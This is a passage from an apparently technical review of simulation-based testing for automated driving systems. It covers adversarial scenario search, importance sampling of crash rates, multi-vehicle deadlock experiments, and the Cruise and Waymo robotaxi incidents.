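Some of these crashes were compound events that nobody had written down. In one, a car ahead on the right cut in and made the ego vehicle brake. This opened a space, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind on the right moved into it and caused a crash. In another, three cars boxed the ego vehicle in. A library could hold separate tests for a cut-in, a lane change from behind and an accelerating neighbour without producing either sequence.

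But three human drivers rarely work together to trap a fourth. Before a developer changes the software in response to such a crash, it helps to know whether a good driver would have avoided it and how often similar crashes happen.

### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises most danger-seeking methods for ignoring what a vehicle can physically do. A car travelling at 16 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 16 m to stop, even with instant reactions. If the search places a pedestrian 10 m ahead in a lane with no way round, the car will hit the pedestrian however good its software is. The paper calls this a false rejection. A search rewarded for collisions is likely to produce such cases because the collision is unavoidable.

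The paper also describes the opposite error, false acceptance. If a car approaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it pass through without adjusting, a careful system and a reckless one both succeed. A useful test has to be hard enough to require a response but still allow a correct one.

Xiao and colleagues address the first error by including responsibility in the search. Their program, CARS, scores the surrounding vehicles at every step by the threat they pose and takes control of the most threatening one. If another vehicle scores higher for several frames, CARS switches to it, which happened in 12–16% of runs. A generative model trained on traffic data generates several plausible movements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them towards collisions.

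To decide whether the ADS was at fault, CARS uses a model of the "careful and competent" driver on whom Regulation 157 bases its requirements. CARS counts a collision against the ADS only if the modeled driver would have avoided it in the same encounter.

The main experiment tested a research planner in city traffic from the nuScenes dataset. The reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced, about twice the share for the best of three rival generators. The rate of impossible movements was only 0.04%. With two other models of a good driver, the avoidable share was 79.7% and 97.1%. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, while 2.2% were unavoidable for all of them.

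This is strong evidence against the claim that adversarial tests mostly produce unavoidable collisions, though it is weaker away from city streets. Without retraining, the avoidable share was 76.4% on Chinese motorways and 57.5% at German roundabouts, where Xiao and colleagues note that a reference driver who responds by braking has fewer ways to avoid a collision. Responsibility also depends partly on which of the three models is used, since about one collision in four counts as the ADS's fault under at least one model and as unavoidable under another.

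A reference of this kind covers the response to a conflict, not the driving that led up to it. A cautious driver may drop back from a swaying lorry long before anything falls off it, but a model that differs from the ADS only in how fast and how hard it brakes does not account for that. A developer who discards all "unavoidable" crashes may therefore discard some that better anticipation would have prevented.

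### From a list of failures to a crash rate

None of these counts measures risk on the road. Foresee's 122 collisions come from moments chosen because they were dangerous, and a tester can raise the number by searching longer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of work falsification and distinguishes it from estimating the probability of a failure in natural traffic. Importance sampling connects the two. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each crash less weight to compensate.

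Suppose a certain kind of cut-in occurs in one run in 100,000 when the simulator reproduces natural traffic, and the ego vehicle crashes in 1% of these cut-ins. The crash rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per run, so the tester would need a billion runs to see 100 crashes.

Now the tester sets the simulator to produce the cut-in in half of all runs. It is then 50,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts for only one 50,000th, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. In 20,000 runs there are 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes, and the estimate is:

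100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁷

This is the same answer, with about the same precision, from one 50,000th of the runs. The general formula for n runs is:

Crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's events in natural traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the tester's simulator.

In a realistic simulation, q is hard to choose because a crash may depend on hundreds of small decisions by several drivers. Feng and colleagues learned it from their edited training data. Most vehicles behave as in recorded traffic most of the time, but at selected moments the network sets the probability that a selected vehicle makes a hostile move. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

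| Vehicle and setting | Natural traffic | Learned adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 m of two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated car, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car with Autoware, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car with Autoware, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove on a closed track while a computer simulated the traffic around it, so crashes caused no damage. Almost any developer could run 117 tests on a track, though few could run 20 million. In the first row, the estimated crash rates by type and severity also agreed with those from natural traffic, and the same adversaries worked about as efficiently on a second driving model without retraining.

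The learned adversaries reduce the number of tests needed by a smaller factor than they raise the crash rate. At the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per test, 190 million tests yield about 30 crashes. With the adversaries, the ego vehicle crashed in about 0.3% of tests, so 91,000 tests yield nearly 300. The same precision requires about ten times as many crashes because their weights are unequal, and a few crashes with large weights dominate the sum.

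The estimate also depends on how accurately the model represents natural traffic. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, which are two layers of a six-layer scheme for describing scenarios. Weather, roadworks, signs and lost data connections belong to the other four layers, so the estimated crash rate does not account for problems with any of them.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

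Importance sampling is correct on average only if q is greater than zero for every event that can happen in traffic and lead to a crash, as Feng and colleagues state. In the cut-in example, suppose a load falls from a lorry in one natural run in a million, and the ego vehicle crashes in half of these cases. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the crash rate, which brings the true figure to 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the simulator contains no falling loads, the estimate stays at 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of six. The tester still sees 100 crashes and the same narrow margin of error, so nothing in the results shows that falling loads are missing.

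A study can meet this condition and still usually underestimate the crash rate. Suppose the 10,000 runs without the cut-in, half of the total, reproduce natural traffic, including falling loads. The chance that at least one of them ends in a crash with a load is about 0.5%. If the tester repeated the study 200 times, about 199 of the repeats would again produce an estimate of 10⁻⁷. The other would contain one extra crash with a weight of 2, which would raise its estimate to 10⁻⁴, more than 150 times the true rate. The average over all 200 would be right, but a developer who runs the study once will probably get the low estimate. Arief and colleagues describe this underestimation as dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

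One safeguard is to run some tests from natural traffic without filtering them. The program by Yang and colleagues draws a situation from natural traffic and, with a fixed probability ε, runs it regardless of the predicted risk. Otherwise it keeps drawing until a neural network predicts a high chance of failure. Yang and colleagues point out that this covers every possible failure with probability one, but the guarantee holds only for unlimited testing. If ε is 10%, a failure that occurs once in ten million natural tests, and that the network does not predict, takes about 300 million tests to appear with 95% probability. Finding such a failure therefore still requires most of the testing that the method was meant to avoid.

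Developers often generate libraries of dangerous scenarios by testing a surrogate, a stand-in model of the vehicle, and the scenarios then fail to challenge a real system that works differently. To address this, the program retrains its network on the results as testing proceeds. When tests are scarce, it only adjusts the weights of several existing predictions.

Arief and colleagues train a network on a first batch of runs to recognise dangerous cases. Their method then finds the most likely case in each dangerous region and concentrates the remaining runs around those cases. It needed 43 times fewer runs than natural sampling to reach 10% precision, and over 600 times fewer in a test of traffic-sign recognition. But the method concentrates no runs around dangerous regions that the first batch missed.

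A more cautious variant of the method overestimates the size of the dangerous regions to give an upper limit on the crash rate. The limit is valid only if a vehicle that fails at one setting also fails at every more extreme one. This is the rationality that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* looked for in its eight autopilots, so developers of many current systems cannot assume the limit holds.

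### New scenario types from crash reports

All these searches are limited to a space that somebody has defined. DriveFuzz can produce a pedestrian in the rain on a slippery bend, but not a riderless horse, because its list of actors includes only vehicles and pedestrians. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, observe that most research improves the search over numerical parameters, such as speeds and gaps, but takes the type of scenario as given. They propose drawing new types from the crash reports that companies operating ADSs must file with NHTSA.

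Each report has some fixed fields, such as road type and the vehicles' movements, and a plain-language description. A program groups similar reports. GPT-5.2, a language model, then rewrites a description to remove irrelevant details and anything the simulator cannot reproduce, converts the text into simulator settings, and adjusts those settings after a first run to bring the vehicles closer together.

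Parashar and Fan tested a simple rule-based driver in the MetaDrive simulator with a budget of 20 scenarios. Seventeen scenarios matched the intended type. Four of the 20 ended in a collision at the first attempt. All four included roadworks, which the language model had added by mistake in one case. One round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16 scenarios. The driver coped well with vehicles ahead, although it sometimes braked early and wavered. It hit vehicles beside it in a roundabout and often ran into traffic cones.

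Only nine of the 235 reports involved roadworks, so sampling in proportion to frequency would probably have produced one roadworks scenario or none. Because the researchers grouped the reports first, their very small test set included this rare condition. However, they did not compare their scenarios with random or hand-written ones, and it is easy to find failures in a basic driver that hits cones.

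Turning the reports into scenarios also removes much of their variety. Of 1,911 crashes with a readable description, the researchers kept the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because the simulator handles these movements easily. Each scenario centres on the ego vehicle and one other. Where a report lacked useful detail about the crash, the language model generated a plausible story. The scenarios therefore combine details of real failures with details the model invented. Zhou and colleagues raise the related concern that scenarios from language models can read well and still break the laws of motion.

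Do and colleagues think that a language model's general knowledge is a poor guide to the weaknesses of a particular system. A search can give two crashes the same score even though one vehicle detected the hazard late and the other focused on the wrong part of the road. Their program, SPHINX, therefore starts by recording which parts of the image influenced each of the driving network's decisions, how uncertain the network was and how erratically it steered. A vision-language model uses this evidence to diagnose a weakness, such as reacting late to oncoming cars, and a language model writes scenarios that target it. Retraining on these scenarios made several driving networks more robust than retraining on scenarios from earlier generators. The method needs access to the network's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester usually lacks.

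### Waymo's World Model

A scenario file can place a horse on the road only if the simulator has a model of a horse. World models remove this restriction because they generate the scene. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data along with camera images, so that its driving software receives the same kinds of input as on the road.

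Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change how the ego vehicle drives, for example to see whether it could have safely gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

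The first kind of control is directly relevant to Hauer and colleagues' lane-change problem. A simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive has no images of places the original car did not go, so its images degrade when new software takes a different path. The World Model fills in the missing images, so a developer can start from a recorded situation and let each software version drive through it in its own way.

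Recordings from even a very large fleet cannot replace searching for failures in simulation. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but an event that occurs once in a billion miles would most likely still be missing from their recordings.

Waymo's announcement consists of demonstrations. It does not report how many failures were found, compare the results with those of the company's earlier simulators, or measure whether the software behaves in a generated flood as it would in a real one. Being able to generate a scene also does not mean the software can handle it. In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water, according to *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese trade column.

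When a simulator can generate anything, it is also harder to tell what a result means for safety. Importance sampling needs p(x), the natural probability of each scene, and nobody has a usable figure for elephants on city streets. If the software fails in 30 of 100 generated encounters with an elephant, the developer has found a weakness but cannot convert that failure rate into a crash rate. A person or a language model must also suggest such a scene before the World Model can generate it.

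## Simulation experiments with several automated vehicles at once

The searches described so far test one ADS at a time. An adversary may learn to respond to the ego vehicle, as in the motorway experiment by Feng and colleagues, but it does so to cause a crash rather than to complete its own journey. Automated cars on the road increasingly meet one another, and each adjusts to the others while trying to reach its destination safely.

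Scripted actors cannot show this mutual adjustment. Let a(t) and b(t) be the positions and speeds of two cars at step t, and let f be the driving software. When the second car is scripted, its states b(0), b(1), b(2) and so on are fixed in advance, and only the first car reacts:

a(t + 1) = f(a(t), b(t))

When both cars run the software, a second equation joins the first:

b(t + 1) = f(b(t), a(t))

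When two automated cars share a simulation, each responds to the other's last move, so a small hesitation by one can lead to increasingly large reactions from both. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted one, but the two collide when both are automated and their starting points and destinations are unchanged.

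### Two cautious cars at a junction

Suppose two identical cars approach a junction from opposite directions. Car A is going straight on, and car B is about to turn left across A's path. Each car's software makes it stop if another vehicle could reach the crossing point within four seconds, and wait until that vehicle has passed.

Both cars pass when the developer tests each one against a scripted driver who always goes first. Car A stops, lets the scripted driver turn left in front of it, and drives on after three seconds. Car B stops, lets the scripted driver go straight through, and completes its turn.

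When A and B meet, both stop. Each waits for the other to pass because the other could still reach the crossing point within four seconds, so neither ever moves. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of manoeuvres to illustrate a deadlock, a state in which several vehicles wait for one another in a cycle.

When identical cars stop for each other at the same moment, a random wait before setting off works better than a fixed one. With a fixed wait of five seconds, the cars set off together, detect each other and stop again. If two cars each pick a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, they pick the same number only one time in ten, and they can then try again.

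Once developers know about the deadlock, they can reproduce A's half of it with a scripted car that stops at the junction and never leaves. But a tester who has not seen the deadlock has little reason to script such odd behaviour. Testers also cannot use the script to check whether a remedy gets both cars moving, because the scripted car would stay where it is.

### DoppelTest

In 2023, Huai, Chen and colleagues published *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, in which they replaced scripted cars with cars running copies of the driving software under test. They did this mainly to establish which crashes were the software's fault. A scripted car that ignores traffic causes many crashes that reveal no fault in the software, but if every car runs the same software, a crash between two of them must expose a fault in it.

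The tool DoppelTest ran up to five copies of Apollo 7.0 on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, along with scripted pedestrians. Each scenario lasted 30 seconds. An evolutionary search favoured scenarios in which the cars came close to one another, had crossing routes, made many different decisions and broke rules.

In 240 hours, the tool produced 165 scenarios with a violation. The researchers discarded 42 in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had right of way. They attributed the other 123 to Apollo and sorted them into eight types of fault. For comparison, they spent another 240 hours testing a single copy of Apollo among obstacles that moved at constant speed and ignored traffic. This produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, none of them Apollo's fault. In 1,097, an obstacle hit Apollo from behind.

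The result of 123 violations to none overstates what the extra automated cars contributed. Forty of the violations were not collisions: 33 were rolling stops at stop signs, which can happen on an empty road, five were red-light offences and two were failures to plan a route. The other 83 were collisions, some of which may have involved pedestrians.

The single-vehicle comparison was also crude, since its obstacles never braked. Xiao and colleagues' program tests one ADS at a time too, yet a careful driver would have avoided most of the collisions it produced. A single-vehicle search as good as theirs might also have found many of the 83.

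One of DoppelTest's collisions did depend on a chain of decisions by three cars:

1. The yellow car moves into the oncoming lane to pass the green car, which has stopped.
2. The red car approaches in that lane. The yellow car gives way to it by stopping on the centre line.
3. The red car now finds its own lane blocked, so it tries to go round the yellow car. The green car is in the way, and the red car stops on the centre line too.
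4. The yellow car sees that the red car has stopped and carries on back to its original lane. The green car has meanwhile started moving at 10 m/s, and the two collide.

A script written in advance would be unlikely to contain this sequence, because each step is a response to the one before. Huai and colleagues suggest that a car finishing such a manoeuvre should check more carefully for traffic in the lane it is entering. A developer can correct the fault in a single car's software, although it took several cars to expose it.

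### EVITA

Cavaleri and colleagues' tool, EVITA, searches for varied interactions instead of violations. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and a nearby vehicle, traffic light or road sign probably caused the change. For one of the two systems they tested, EVITA detects changes by comparing the car's current planned path with the one from a tenth of a second earlier and adding up the distances between them. It then classifies each change by direction and size, such as a large shift backwards and to the left. An evolutionary search favours scenarios that contain many interactions, differ from earlier scenarios and use few cars.

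The researchers ran ten repetitions of a comparison with DoppelTest on two systems. They tested FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, in the CommonRoad simulator with two to eight cars on five stretches of motorway and suburban road. For the version of Apollo published with DoppelTest, they used two to five cars on the same street in Sunnyvale.

On FrenetiX, EVITA found more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on all five maps and more collisions on four. On Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. Kinds are defined by the point of impact, relative speed and angle, so 14 kinds may not be 14 different faults. On the motorway maps, most of EVITA's scenarios had only two to four cars, which makes it easier for an engineer to find the cause of a collision than in DoppelTest's scenarios, most of which had five or more.

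Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this explanation, but the Apollo results do not. On Apollo, EVITA and DoppelTest triggered similar numbers of interactions, and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. EVITA still found more than three times as many kinds of collision, so something else in its search must have helped. Developers therefore cannot yet use the variety of interactions to measure how thorough a set of multi-vehicle tests is at finding crashes.

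Cavaleri and colleagues did not run a single-vehicle search for comparison, so their results do not show how many of the 53 collisions such a search would have missed. To find out, someone would have to run a good single-vehicle search with the same computing time and compare the faults behind the collisions that each search finds.

### Deadlocks in STCLocker and Drivora

Deadlocks are a clearer case, because they require at least two automated cars waiting for each other in a circle. STCLocker looks for deadlocks by drawing a graph with one point for each car. It adds an arrow from car A to car B if A has stopped and B's predicted path conflicts with the path A was about to take. It treats a closed loop of arrows as a deadlock.

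The tool also adjusts starting times so that cars need the same space at the same time. If one car reaches a crossing point after 8 seconds and another after 12, the tool starts the first car 2 seconds later and the second car 2 seconds earlier, so both should arrive after 10 seconds. When the routes do not cross, the tool tries new ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested two research systems in the CARLA simulator, with up to about six automated cars at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway entrance. The systems were Roach, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA, a modular system whose cars communicate and cooperate. The researchers reviewed recordings of every deadlock the program flagged. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with two hours of testing per site in each repetition.

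| Search | Roach: flagged | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: flagged | OpenCDA: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest's search | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker reported 188 deadlocks and DoppelTest's search reported 59, but human reviewers confirmed only half of the 188. Counting only confirmed deadlocks, STCLocker found 2.8 times as many as DoppelTest's search.

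At 57 seconds per scenario, an eight-hour random search covers about 500 scenarios, so roughly 1% of random scenarios with Roach and 4% with OpenCDA ended in a confirmed deadlock. Deadlock is therefore common enough in these two systems for a random search to find it. Communication between vehicles did not prevent it. In one case at the motorway entrance, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a group, the group's leader slowed down to avoid it, and both stopped.

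However, a stationary car is weak evidence of a deadlock. When the researchers replaced the graph with a simple timer that flagged cars standing still, human reviewers confirmed only 46% of the flagged cases as deadlocks for Roach and 20% for OpenCDA. Many cars get stuck for reasons that don't involve other automated cars, and tests with one automated car can expose those.

*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a common platform for such experiments, which connects 12 driving systems and five search methods to CARLA and can run any number of automated cars in a scenario. In a demonstration, the platform found a deadlock among three cars running the same driving system. The researchers describe this as emergent behaviour that tests with a single automated vehicle cannot capture. The paper presents only this case, without a count of deadlocks or a comparison with another method,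 so it shows that such a failure can occur in simulation but not how often.

All these experiments use the same ADS in every car. A city with several operators will have different systems on the same roads, and two systems that each cooperate well with their own copies may misinterpret each other's behavior. Drivora's 12 systems alone would give 66 mixed pairs to test.

### A different meaning of "emergent"

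Some papers use "emergent" for failures inside a single vehicle. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for failures that arise between perception, planning and control. The "agents" of the title are parts of the testing software, not vehicles. One generates scenarios with perception errors, another checks whether the errors changed the driving too much, and a third decides what to try next. They share results through a common store.

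The researchers tested this program, CREAD, in HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator. They compared it with the scenario generator alone and with a version whose parts did not share results.

| Failures per 100 scenarios | CREAD | No sharing | Generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 52 | 58 | 38 |

Sharing results helped a great deal on the motorway but not at the roundabout. The car followed fixed rules and had no perception software, so the program imitated perception errors by distorting the positions and speeds the car received. The experiment is relevant to compound events that combine a perception error with difficult traffic, but it provides no evidence about failures among several automated vehicles.

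### The argument that safe vehicles make safe traffic

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that developers do not need large multi-vehicle tests. Traffic rules assign each vehicle a free space along its route, and two vehicles can collide only if at least one leaves its own space. If every vehicle drives safely within its own space, traffic as a whole is safe, however many vehicles there are.

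The developer therefore needs to test only how one vehicle behaves in three kinds of situation: following a road, merging and crossing. For merging and crossing, the researchers consider it enough to include the ego vehicle, one vehicle arriving on the other road and one vehicle ahead.

Their conditions for a merge show how this works. Let B(v) be the distance a car needs to brake from speed v to a stop, and let L be the speed limit on the main road. The ego vehicle takes time T to reach the merging point and arrives there at speed w. It may go only if:

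Distance of the arriving car from the merging point ≥ L × T + B(L)

Distance from the merging point to the car ahead ≥ B(w)

Suppose the ego vehicle is 12 m from the merging point, moving at 4 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s². It reaches the point in 2 seconds, at 8 m/s. If the speed limit is 16 m/s and every car can brake at 8 m/s², an arriving car can travel 32 m in those 2 seconds and then needs 16 m to stop, so it must start at least 48 m away. The ego vehicle needs 4 m to stop, so the car ahead must be at least 4 m beyond the merging point. A tester places the two cars at exactly these distances. If the ego vehicle merges safely with these gaps, it should also do so with larger ones, so this one test can replace a grid of easier ones.

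Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, supply the proof that safe driving in each type of situation adds up to a safe journey. Together, the two papers rest on these premises:

- A separate perception module gives the vehicle an accurate picture of its surroundings.
- Other road users within view obey the traffic rules.
- Each vehicle can always brake within its free space, and treats the limit of its view as if a vehicle might be there.
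- The moves from one type of situation to the next meet certain timing conditions.
- No central system coordinates the vehicles. They affect one another through the space they occupy, and this influence runs in one direction, for example from the car ahead to the car behind.

The argument accounts well for some of the failures described earlier. In the line of ten braking cars, each car that keeps a full braking distance avoids the one ahead, whether the line has ten cars or a thousand. In DoppelTest's three-car collision, the yellow car entered a lane in which the green car was approaching from behind, and a lane-change test with one approaching car checks for that mistake. But such a test normally starts with the ego vehicle in a lane. The yellow car had stopped halfway between two lanes, so someone would have to think of that starting position to test it.

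A test at the boundary can replace easier tests only if the autopilot is rational, and most of the eight autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* were not. Li and colleagues also found that the four open autopilots they tested sometimes failed, or waited needlessly, in easier cases. Their boundary tests expose faults well, but passing them proves less about the easier cases than it should in theory.

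### Rule-breaking, deadlock and shared services

The proof assumes that drivers obey the rules, so it doesn't apply if another driver runs a red light. Li and colleagues could reply that an ADS is not to blame for such a crash, and that a test should establish responsibility. That standard is reasonable for finding software faults but too narrow for estimating how many people will be hurt, so a developer who relies on it also needs separate tests with drivers who break rules.

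A street full of automated cars can also fail to meet the conditions of the proof. In DoppelTest, copies of Apollo rolled through stop signs and drove off while the light was red.

Deadlock is a more basic problem because it can occur even when every premise about safe driving holds. Computer scientists distinguish safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens), and the proof covers only safety. Cars A and B can stay in their own spaces at the junction forever without colliding.

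The defenders also expect an ADS to go when it safely can, and their tests look for excessive caution. Car A had priority over B's left turn, so it should have gone, and a test with one other car could expose its mistake. But the traffic rules do not always give one car priority over the rest. If four cars reach a junction at the same moment and each must give way to the car on its right, all four obey the rule and wait. Each car's decision then depends on the next car's, in a loop that a test with only one arriving car cannot create.

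Li and colleagues class over-caution and the congestion it may cause as minor deficiencies. That seems right for one car that hesitates at a junction, but it is harder to accept for a halt on a motorway or for dozens of cars blocking a city's streets, as in the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages.

Vehicles that share a service, such as remote assistance, can delay one another even when they are far apart on the road. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 50 remote assistants, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On a normal day, the cars send ten requests a minute and get answers quickly. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars ask for confirmation at once, the last car waits 20 minutes. If each dark junction requires a new confirmation, the average car gets through only one junction every 20 minutes.

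Every car in this fleet could pass a test in which it meets a dark traffic light, stops safely and drives on when a human replies. The problem can arise even when the cars are far apart, because they compete for staff rather than road space. A tester can find it only by simulating the fleet and its control room together, or by calculating the queue for staff.

### Limits of the multi-vehicle experiments

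The experiments with several automated cars would have missed this queue too. They involved at most about eight cars, with no remote assistance and no system that sends vehicles to passengers. The EVITA and DoppelTest runs lasted 20 or 30 seconds. STCLocker ran for longer but flagged a deadlock after about five seconds at a standstill, so its figures do not show how many jams would have lasted for minutes.

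The simulators also gave the cars the exact positions of other vehicles, without sensor errors. This helps researchers isolate faults in planning, but it leaves out cases in which one car miscalculates another's position and the error spreads as the cars react to each other. The systems tested were open-source or research software. A commercial ADS may already be able to break a deadlock, or may have different faults, and only its developer can easily run many copies of it together.

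Like other searches for failures, these experiments cannot show how often failures would happen on the road. That would also depend on how often automated cars meet. If they make up 1% of traffic and are spread evenly, only one in 100 of the vehicles that an automated car meets is also automated. But robotaxis gather at depots, stations and concert venues, where most of the nearby cars may belong to the same fleet.

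Carmakers and robotaxi operators may reasonably set different priorities. In *From Research to Practice*, practitioners at one car company judged deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, although they thought the subject might matter more where many automated vehicles operate together. Five of them rated 12 open questions about testing, and the question of how much testing is enough for several interacting road users tied for the lowest score, 2.8 out of 5.

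## What incidents, recalls and crash rates of deployed fleets show

Robotaxi fleets in the United States and China have now driven hundreds of millions of kilometres with nobody at the wheel, so simulation results can be compared with a real-world record. That record includes a compound event in which one car badly injured a pedestrian, two evenings on which many cars stopped in traffic at once, and several recalls. It also includes crash rates well below those of human drivers, at least for Waymo.

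### Cruise, San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove off with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are measured from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

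| Seconds | On the street | In the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | Moving at 5.5 mph, it soon predicts that she will clear its lane, and it keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | It has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that meet, but its software does not consider a collision between them |
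| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | It continues at about 17.6 mph and a second later loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | It speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | It detects an unidentified obstacle and sends the command to brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | It classifies the frontal impact as a side impact |
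| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | One twentieth of a second later, it starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops again after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) | A spinning wheel has triggered a gradual stop |

The car dragged the pedestrian because it followed a rule that Cruise had written for a different kind of crash. After a side impact, the software tried to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic, whereas after a frontal impact it would have kept the car where it was. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Without the wheel spin, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

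Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable, but Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman points to an earlier chance to avoid the impact, when the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, although Californian law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

Cruise's leaders described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case", and some staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. Both views have some merit. The full sequence, with its oncoming traffic and map error, may never happen again, and few experts would have written it as a test scenario.

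A developer could have found these faults without reproducing the full sequence. A test in which a person lands 6.6 m in front of a car travelling at 18 mph could have exposed the late braking, and one that starts with a person under the front wheel could have exposed the decision to drive off. Tests that start after a crash are easy to leave out because tests usually check whether the ego vehicle avoids one. In the cut-in test of Regulation 157, for example, the result is decided once the vehicles touch.

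Such a test also needs realistic camera images. One of the car's side cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them, and Koopman infers that its training data contained no such images. A simulator that passed "person under vehicle" directly to the planning software would not have exposed this failure.

Exponent identified no hardware or software fault as the cause, so the crash falls under ISO 21448, not ISO 26262. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 driverless cars. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

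Engineers can check whether the software now handles a past crash by adding it to their scenario library and replaying it with each new version. A pass is much stronger evidence that the software would avoid a repeat of that crash than that it would avoid one caused by a different misinterpretation.

### Waymo, San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

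A car that is unsure about a dark signal may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described to the California Public Utilities Commission how this check broke down:

1. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon. For the next five hours, the cars had no notable trouble with them.
2. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above its usual level, and the answers took longer.
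3. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion.
4. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

During the San Francisco power outages, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The local transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. An official told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

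Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 63, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it is an upper limit on stops at dark signals.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, a mobile phone outage that cut the cars off from their base. Waymo's explanation fits the facts better, because requests that never reach the staff cannot create a backlog. Gaps in mobile coverage may still have made some of the delays worse.

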